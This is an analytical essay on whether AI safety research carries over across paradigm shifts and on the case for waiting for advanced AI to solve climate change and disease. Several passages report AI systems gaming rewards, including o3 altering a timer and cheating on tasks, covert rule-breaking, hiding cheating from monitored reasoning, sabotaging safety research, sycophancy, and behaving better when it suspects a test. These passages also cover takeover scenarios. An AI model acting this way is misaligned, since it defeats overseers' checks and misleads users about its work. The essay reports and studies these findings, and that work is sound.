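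The best evidence for both replies is a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices. OpenAI later used the same method to make language models follow instructions, an important step in building ChatGPT. Work on reward specification thus carried over from simulated robots and video games to a very different kind of system, and helped make it popular. Christiano and his colleagues had safety in mind, though other people might have found the method anyway for commercial reasons.

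Christiano had made a general case for such work in November 2016, before Gauthier wrote. He focused on what he called prosaic AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and it would be prosaic if engineers built it from known methods without new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%. To show the danger, he imagined a company run by a system trained to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper goods than any firm run by people, but it might also extort money or manipulate governments, since both can be profitable.

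He argued that researchers could study such a system almost as well in 2016 as they could once it existed, because most proposals for making it safe did not depend on its details. Even if the proposals did depend on them, he thought researchers could still assume the most likely design. If that design had a probability *q* of being correct, knowing the details in advance would make their work at most 1/*q* times as productive, or four times if *q* were 25%.

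Christiano also thought that prosaic AGI was more probable if AGI came soon, and that safety work was perhaps ten times as valuable in that case, because there would be less time to do it later. Even if AGI needed new ideas, he thought it would probably still use many of the old techniques, so researchers would still have to deal with the problems those techniques caused. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought it was probably impossible to make prosaic AGI safe. Christiano answered that such claims are very hard to establish, and that strong evidence for one would be useful because it would give developers a reason to cooperate or choose another approach.

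Christiano and Gauthier disagreed mainly about *q*, the probability of the likeliest design. Christiano's limit is reassuring only if researchers can name that design and give it a decent probability. If the winning design is one that nobody has thought of, *q* could be 1% and the limit could be a hundred times. But Christiano's advice was sensible even for someone who shared Gauthier's doubts, because researchers can't study a design nobody has thought of.

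### The paradigm eight years on

Unlike most people who predict a paradigm change, Gauthier listed the assumptions he expected to become obsolete. He thought most of them would be obsolete "within decades", so any verdict after eight years is provisional. The table compares his list with frontier systems, the most capable AI models of the day.

| Assumption in 2018 | Frontier systems in late 2026 |
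|---|---|
| Engineers train a system offline, then deploy it | Mostly holds |
| Systems learn by reinforcement, in separate time steps | Holds, and takes up more of the training |
| Conditions stay stable and data samples are independent | Weaker, because an agent's actions change what it meets next |
| Agents choose from a fixed set of actions | Holds only formally |
| Designers specify what each action does | No longer holds for agents that use computers |
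| Systems learn by following gradients | Holds |
| Models have a fixed set of parameters | Holds, though many models also look things up |
| Systems pursue separate tasks or objectives | Weaker, because one model does many kinds of work |
| Probabilistic inference is the framework for learning | Weaker, because later training rewards results |

Four of the nine still hold, four have weakened and one no longer holds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how developers now build a frontier model. They first use gradient-based learning to train a large neural network to predict human-made data, mostly text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) in whatever direction reduces its errors. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned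 a reward. In the year before the report, these later stages began to use as much computing power as the first, or more. Finally, the developers freeze the parameters and release the model.

Actions have changed the most. A language model still picks one word fragment at a time from a fixed list, which is a choice among discrete actions in Gauthier's sense. But these fragments can form any message or computer program, and when an agent runs a program, it takes actions that its designers did not specify beforehand. Genewein and colleagues mention, for example, one AI run that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

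Current research could also overturn assumptions that still hold, such as the assumption that a model stays the same after release. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google Research presented in October 2026, in which a model has waking and sleeping phases. While awake, it keeps new information in short-term memory. While asleep, it moves this information into its long-term parameters and practises on examples it has made up. In one test, a model learned several languages one after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones. Google has not announced a product that works this way. If it releases one, the model would change after its pre-release safety tests, so developers would have to keep testing it. This would be a clear case of what Gauthier warned about.

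A challenge to gradient-based learning is much less advanced. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six American universities gave a model its own parameters, some graded maths answers and a programming tool, but no training software. In its best session, the model edited its parameters directly and raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions, and smaller models made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody has independently repeated the result, and nearly all of the model's knowledge came from ordinary training.

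Whether any of this counts as a new paradigm depends on how "paradigm" is defined. Gauthier cited learning after deployment as a challenge to the paradigm of 2018. Genewein and colleagues call it an evolution of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture, which they consider nearly impossible to predict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, defines the paradigm more broadly still, as learning and search that improve with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The paradigm in that sense has not changed since 2018, and the wake-and-sleep method would not change it.

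Shah and colleagues accept Gauthier's main point. They base their plans on the current paradigm continuing, and they admit that if another replaces it, many of those plans "will no longer be appropriate". They think this is unlikely in the near future because the current paradigm has a large lead in expertise and investment, keeps delivering progress and has no mature rival. The horse trade could have claimed much the same in 1895, when the car was not yet a mature rival, and it would have been right for about ten more years. These reasons justify planning about five years ahead, the period Shah and colleagues examine, but not thirty.

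### The problems of 2016

One can test whether researchers were working on the wrong problems by taking a list from the time and seeing what became of each item. The best-known list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three colleagues, 2016). It describes five problems, chosen so that researchers could start experiments on them at once, and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

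Reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, is the problem that has changed least. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. For example, when asked to make a program faster, it altered the timer. On a broader set of software tasks it cheated in fewer than 1% of runs, and METR thought this was partly because o3 could read the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 whether users would want this behaviour, it answered no every time. In 2016 the difficulty had seemed to be that designers could not write down everything they wanted. By 2025 a model could state what people wanted fairly well, but its training had rewarded something else.

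These reports count against Gauthier's example. He thought reward specification would matter only if at least four of his assumptions held, including a fixed set of actions and effects that designers specify. Those two assumptions largely no longer hold for agents that write and run programs, yet reward specification has become harder, because an agent that can do anything on a computer has more ways to cheat. The problem seems to depend more simply on some process selecting behaviour by its score. Amodei and colleagues mention an experiment in which artificial evolution was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but the winning circuit worked as a radio and picked up signals from a nearby computer. That experiment used neither gradients nor reinforcement learning. Economists know a version of the problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people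 make it a target. In 1960, long before any of the methods on Gauthier's list were in common use for AI, Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

The 2016 paper also asked how people can supervise a system when checking its work takes too much time. That problem has grown and changed. The cleaning robot's owner could judge whether an office was clean but didn't have time to inspect it every day. Shah and colleagues worry about systems whose work their overseers cannot judge at all, and want AI systems to help with the checking. Genewein and colleagues say nobody has yet found a way to scale up evaluation as fast as AI systems might improve. One remedy proposed in 2016, training a model to predict human judgements, became standard practice in the form of Christiano's method. Another was to have a high-level agent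 set goals for a hierarchy of lower ones. Developers now use models to assign work to other models, but mainly to get more done.

Side effects were a problem in 2016 because nobody could list everything a robot should leave alone. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase that stands in the way. Language models have learned from text that people dislike broken vases, so this part of the problem has shrunk. But users have reported coding agents that deleted data while trying to fix something else, so this knowledge does not always prevent damage. The main remedy proposed in 2016, penalising an agent for changing its surroundings, has not carried over well. The penalty could, for example, be proportional to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state and the starting one. Amodei and colleagues saw that such an agent would also resist changes made by other people,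 and suggested comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for an agent carrying a heavy box, and harder for one editing a company's software. Shah and colleagues rely instead on oversight, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

The other two problems on the list were about learning. One was how a robot can experiment without doing something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. This matters less for a language model that practises in an isolated computer environment, although the problem returns if the isolation fails. The other was how to make systems behave sensibly in situations unlike their training. The paper's example was speech recognition that failed on noisy recordings but remained confident. Developers have greatly reduced that fault by training on far more varied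 recordings, which was one of the paper's suggestions. But the general problem remains, and chatbots still give wrong answers confidently.

All five problems are therefore still recognisable, but the solutions have a mixed record. This is evidence against the first of Gauthier's consequences and partial evidence for the second. It is weaker than it looks because people remember this list for the very reason that its problems lasted, and because Amodei and Olah went on to help found the AI company Anthropic, so they also influenced which problems the industry came to call safety problems. A fairer test would follow up every AI safety paper from 2016.

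### What the list left out

Amodei and colleagues limited their work to accidents. They named privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse as related problems but left them to others, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing the tricks people use to make chatbots give forbidden answers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a later survey took a wider view of safety that included monitoring and effects on society.

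Flattery falls within the subject of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came close to describing it. The paper suggested that a robot's designers might have to rely on a signal that is easy to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, and warned that such signals don't perfectly match what people care about. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model praised and agreed with users far too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Researchers at Anthropic had already found in 2023 that people comparing answers sometimes prefer a flattering one to a correct one. Flattery is therefore partly a new problem created by progress on an old one, since it came from training on human feedback, a method that had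 made rewards easier to specify.

The 2016 paper also proposed trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, and warned in one sentence that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" them and behave well only around them. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of such behaviour in o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made models behave better, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

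Two other findings have no real counterpart in the paper. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating in its visible reasoning, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor as a training signal for the same reason. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways too, such as sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour. This remedy works only on a system that can read an instruction, so researchers could hardly have tested it on the video-game agents of 2016, and in this case Gauthier was right that some solutions have to wait for the technology.

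### Whether AI belongs in a class with horses and cars

Any argument from horses to AI assumes that the two are alike in the ways that matter. Some writers on AI risk object to the broader argument that AI will probably turn out well because technology usually has. Technology includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors, computer viruses and nerve gas, and the average of such a varied group is a poor guide to a new item. People who cite technology's good record also tend to leave out the chemical and nuclear weapons that governments have restricted. These critics think AI could just as well be compared to weapons, or to the arrival of a more intelligent species.

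Defenders of the broad class answer that nobody has yet built the most advanced systems, so anyone who puts them in a narrower class is guessing, while a large class offers plenty of examples. Others defend a belief in technology only as a starting point that good evidence can override. On that view, someone can expect AI to be very beneficial and still find a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high. The critics have the stronger argument. More examples reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if they differ from AI in a respect that matters, such as how much harm they can do.

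This objection applies less to Gauthier's argument, because he claimed only that paradigms change, not that technology is good or bad. He could also draw on a narrower class of cases, earlier changes within AI. In the 1980s companies built expert systems out of rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. Making one reliable meant checking the rules for gaps and contradictions. Neural networks contain no such list of rules, so those checks were little use for them. This is a closer parallel than the horse, and it supports his point about solutions.

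AI also differs from horses and cars in a way he did not consider, because AI models can learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, illustrated this in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), by imagining a Chrysler paper on trucks that go slightly over the speed limit when they think nobody is watching, for reasons no one is sure of. Volkswagen did sell diesel cars that ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test, but its engineers had written the software to do that. A good manure cart stayed useful for as long as there were horses, but a safety test for AI can stop working even while the paradigm stays the same, because newer models are better at recognising the test.

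## Whether to wait for advanced AI to solve today's problems

Gauthier doubted that today's safety research would remain useful after today's technology was replaced. If AI improves fast enough, the same doubt applies to work on almost anything else. Suppose that within ten years AI can design a drug or a better battery in an afternoon. A human team that designs one before then makes it available at most ten years sooner, and could have spent its money on a problem that AI will not make easy.

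Waiting is sometimes clearly right. In 1999 Chris Gottbrath and colleagues at the University of Arizona considered a calculation that would take *N* months on a computer bought today. Computers were doubling in speed about every 18 months, so a researcher who waited *w* months before buying one would finish after

*w* + *N* × 2^(−*w*/18)

months. Waiting pays whenever *N* is more than about 26. For a 60-month calculation, the best plan is to do nothing for 22 months, buy a computer and finish in month 48. But these researchers could count on faster computers arriving whatever they did in the meantime, and nobody suffered while they waited. Neither is obviously true of climate change or disease.

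### What people have said about climate and disease

Few people say outright that others should stop working on a problem until AI can solve it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, came close in October 2024, when an interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep to its climate goals. He said the goals would not be met anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it" (ITPro, *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*). He was defending data centres and did not suggest that anyone stop building wind turbines. A month earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected from AI.

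Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes both men, calls such predictions wildly optimistic, and points out that Google's emissions had risen by 48% and Microsoft's by 29% in a few years. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, notes that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and asks whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet. Schmidt's financial interest is a reason to check his argument, but does not refute it. The argument's main weakness is that further effort would still matter after a missed climate goal, because three degrees of warming would do more damage than two.

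Campaigners have also examined the companies' claims that AI will help the climate. Joshi (2026) reviewed the evidence for these claims in *The AI Climate Hoax*. AlgorithmWatch's summary of the analysis, also titled *The AI Climate Hoax*, says the evidence for any large benefit is weak, while the damage is well documented. That is a fair complaint about companies that advertise benefits they cannot demonstrate, but it applies less to Schmidt's bet, which was on inventions that nobody has made yet.

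John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk used a climate simulator to estimate how AI could affect warming. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports that electricity for AI adds only about 0.1°C by 2100. The economic growth AI brings could add more. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, and governments adopt no strong new climate policies, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. Sterman accepts that AI might one day lead to inventions that offset this. But an invention has to get from the laboratory to a pilot plant, attract capital and spread around the world, and the ice that Greenland and Antarctica lose in the meantime won't simply refreeze.

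REDD-Monitor, in *AI climate hopium is going to burn the planet*, similarly says that later cuts in emissions will not undo the heating that earlier emissions caused. That is true, but a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would undo part of the heating, though not the losses suffered in the meantime. Some remedies also need no new invention. The World Economic Forum's *Climate change won't wait for AI* (2024) gives the example of making existing buildings more efficient, which saves money and reduces emissions.

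On disease, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but he did not advise biologists to wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, does make a case for waiting. It argues that if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, there is little to gain from spending more now on searching for drug candidates by hand, because AI will soon find far more of them. The argument covers only the search for new molecules, not treating patients, running trials or building clinics. It is also a concession in a paper that mostly argues against waiting.

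### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered, invented or came to believe between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have landed on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

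The same history would not simply have happened faster, because people would still have thought and learned at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its meeting on Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the agency has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would advance as much in those 15 days as it now does in five months.

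They think something like this is likely because research effort could grow so quickly. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do rises about 25-fold a year, as companies buy more chips and get more from each one. They expect AI's contribution to match that of all human researchers within about twenty years. In their model, which allows for discoveries becoming harder to make and for researchers duplicating one another's work, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century's worth of progress. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with people, which leaves a wide margin for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

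Such progress would bring what MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges, many of which would be replacement problems on an enormous scale. AI systems might take control from people, or a few people might use AI to take control from everyone else. New weapons could include drones the size of insects, and one large aircraft hangar could hold enough of them to kill everyone on Earth. A dictator could make a regime permanent by using machines as soldiers and officials, because their loyalty would never change. Governments would have to decide what rights to give AI systems that might be conscious, and who owns the resources of other planets. AI could make people better informed, but it could also persuade them of almost anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count the opportunity for great wealth as a challenge, since societies might fail to share it, and they expect many others that nobody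 has thought of.

### What can be left to later AI

Many people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would prepare only for the first of these dangers. They reason that nothing else will matter if superintelligence has the wrong goals, and that it can solve everything else if it has the right ones. This extends the argument for waiting to the whole future.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept waiting for advanced AI to solve a few problems, but give reasons not to wait on others. They would mostly leave the problems raised by nanotechnology and by techniques for reshaping people's desires until later, because both technologies will probably arrive late, when very capable AI can already help.

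A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. Someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then own the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the country's government.

The chance to act may also pass before advanced AI arrives. Countries are already setting rules on autonomous weapons, and international rules can stay in place for decades. The last major treaty on outer space has barely changed in almost sixty years. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and politicians and company heads who take office now may still be there when the crucial decisions come. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner will no longer have a reason to share. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future to a 20% chance of all of it.

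Finally, early work can change when AI becomes useful and who gets to use it. Researchers can collect the data that a future system will need for training. Governments can change rules that prevent officials from using the best models. Proponents of early work argue that when progress is very rapid, having AI's help a few months sooner could matter a great deal.

These tests fit politics better than the problems people usually mean when they talk about waiting. Climate change and existing diseases are already here, so they pass the first test for acting now, but MacAskill and Moorhouse say little about either. Their drug example compares early with later research and leaves out the people who fall ill in between.

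A critic in the online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the whole paper assumes people can control a superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. The critic put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90% and wanted a worldwide ban on building such systems. One of the authors' replies argued that someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should value work on preventing it sixty times as highly as someone who puts it at 1%. But the first person should still value work on the other challenges about 0.4 times as highly as the second (40/99), because those challenges matter in every future without a takeover. At 90%, the figure falls to about 0.1. If the critic's estimate is right, it also weakens the case for waiting for AI to cure diseases, since a helpful superintelligence would be unlikely.

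### Whether research would speed up that much

Soon after the paper appeared, one critic pointed out that MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth figures include the benefit of better computers each year for AI researchers but not for human researchers, who use them too. The critic also thought the figures relied too much on test scores, and noted that the best AI model had scored only 25% on a set of new mathematics problems. That evidence was out of date within months, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, had already argued that theories of rapidly self-improving AI rest on implausible assumptions about growth. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario does not need AI to improve itself in an accelerating loop, so this objection applies mainly to their more aggressive scenario.

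A more lasting objection is that thinking is only part of research. If AI makes a share *f* of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest as slow as before, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the limiting case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to Amodei's prediction. If 90% of scientific work is routine and AI can do all of it, while the other 10% is insight that has to come step by step, science can go at most ten times as fast. The paper says this yields exactly the five to ten years Amodei predicted, but at ten times the speed, a century of science would still take at least ten years. Finishing in five would require 95% of the work to be routine, and nobody has measured that share to within five percentage points.

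Covid vaccines show how small *f* can be. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Faster design could have saved only those few days. Most of the remaining time went on trials, manufacturing and approval. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, and that running many at once helps only so far, because each discovery suggests what to try next. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that if AI beat people at nearly every scientific task done on a computer, progress would depend on choosing what to study, getting physical evidence, checking results, and having institutions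 that people trust to act on them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipate much of this and reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that the average rate of progress does not depend on the slowest field, so the world could make a century's progress in a decade even if medicine did not advance at all. The point about averages is a reasonable defence of their forecast, but it undermines the argument for waiting, because someone waiting for a cure needs progress in medicine, and advances in mathematics would not make up for the lack of it.

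Economists have raised the same objection about the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit the total. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so on their reasoning an infinite supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer, as the formula gives when *f* is 0.02. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that the paper has figures in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, and that a growth explosion might not be visible until after 2100. The results depend heavily on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, says that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% in the belief that automation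 will come sooner than Jones allows.

Forecasters also doubt that AI progress will suddenly accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth rate of effective computing power for AI would triple by 2029. The paper describes it as plausible that AI will speed up narrow progress, the kind benchmarks record, before it produces major breakthroughs. So far the clearest gains have come where a computer can check the answer, as with the security flaws that AI found in Linux. But both groups expected the mathematics gold medal years later than it came, so their doubts deserve only moderate weight.

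Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also suggests that people who wait for AI's benefits may face some of its dangers first. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack a bank or a virology laboratory long before AI has automated enough of medicine to cure many diseases, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while developing a cure requires every step to succeed.

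### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented, and money and harm are in the same units. A measure costs 300 today and would prevent 20 units of harm a year for 30 years. With probability *p*, a new technology ends the problem after year 10, and the measure is useless from then on. The first ten years bring a certain benefit of 200. The other twenty bring 400, but only if the technology fails to arrive. The expected benefit is

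200 + (1 − *p*) × 400

which is more than 300 if *p* is below 0.75. Someone who is 60% sure of the technology should therefore pay for the measure, and someone who is 90% sure should wait.

Here *p* is the chance that the problem ends, which is lower than the chance that AI becomes able to end it, because someone still has to run trials, build factories and persuade voters.

The technology's arrival date matters as much as its probability. If the technology would end the problem after year *T* instead of year 10, acting is worthwhile when *p* is below 15/(30 − *T*). This threshold is 0.6 if *T* is 5. It rises to 1 if *T* is 15, so acting is then worthwhile unless the technology is certain to come. Being unsure of the date also favours acting. Someone who is 90% sure that the technology will come, but thinks year 10 and year 20 equally likely, can expect a benefit of 330 from acting and should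 pay the 300.

Delays in advanced AI are quite possible. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a scenario in which progress slows and AI systems in 2030 are still only useful assistants that cannot reliably learn new skills.

Irreversible harm changes the result more. Suppose pollution never goes away, so each year's pollution does the same damage in every later year, and the total over 30 years is again 600. A technology that stops new pollution after year 10 leaves the old pollution in place. The first ten years' pollution accounts for about 329 of the 600, so a measure that prevents it is worth its cost of 300 even if the technology is certain to arrive on time. But if the technology could also remove all the old pollution, the measure would save only the 71 units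 of damage done in the first ten years, and acting would be worthwhile only if *p* were below about 0.57. The case for acting on climate change now therefore depends heavily on whether people expect AI to deliver only cheap clean energy or cheap removal of carbon dioxide as well. Neither technology would reverse extinctions or deaths from heatwaves.

The example also assumes that the whole cost falls on the first day. If the measure cost 10 a year and people could stop paying once the technology arrived, they would get 20 units of benefit for every 10 they spent, and acting would be worthwhile whatever *p* was. Cities paid for street cleaning this way before cars. The argument for waiting is much stronger against a dam or a thirty-year research programme that produces nothing until the end.

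*p* also sometimes depends on what people do now. Chemists learned to fix nitrogen because they set out to replace a scarce fertiliser, as Crookes had urged, though his warning was at most one of their reasons. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, mostly over the previous fifty years. If those scientists had waited for AI, there would have been no experimental structures to train AlphaFold on.
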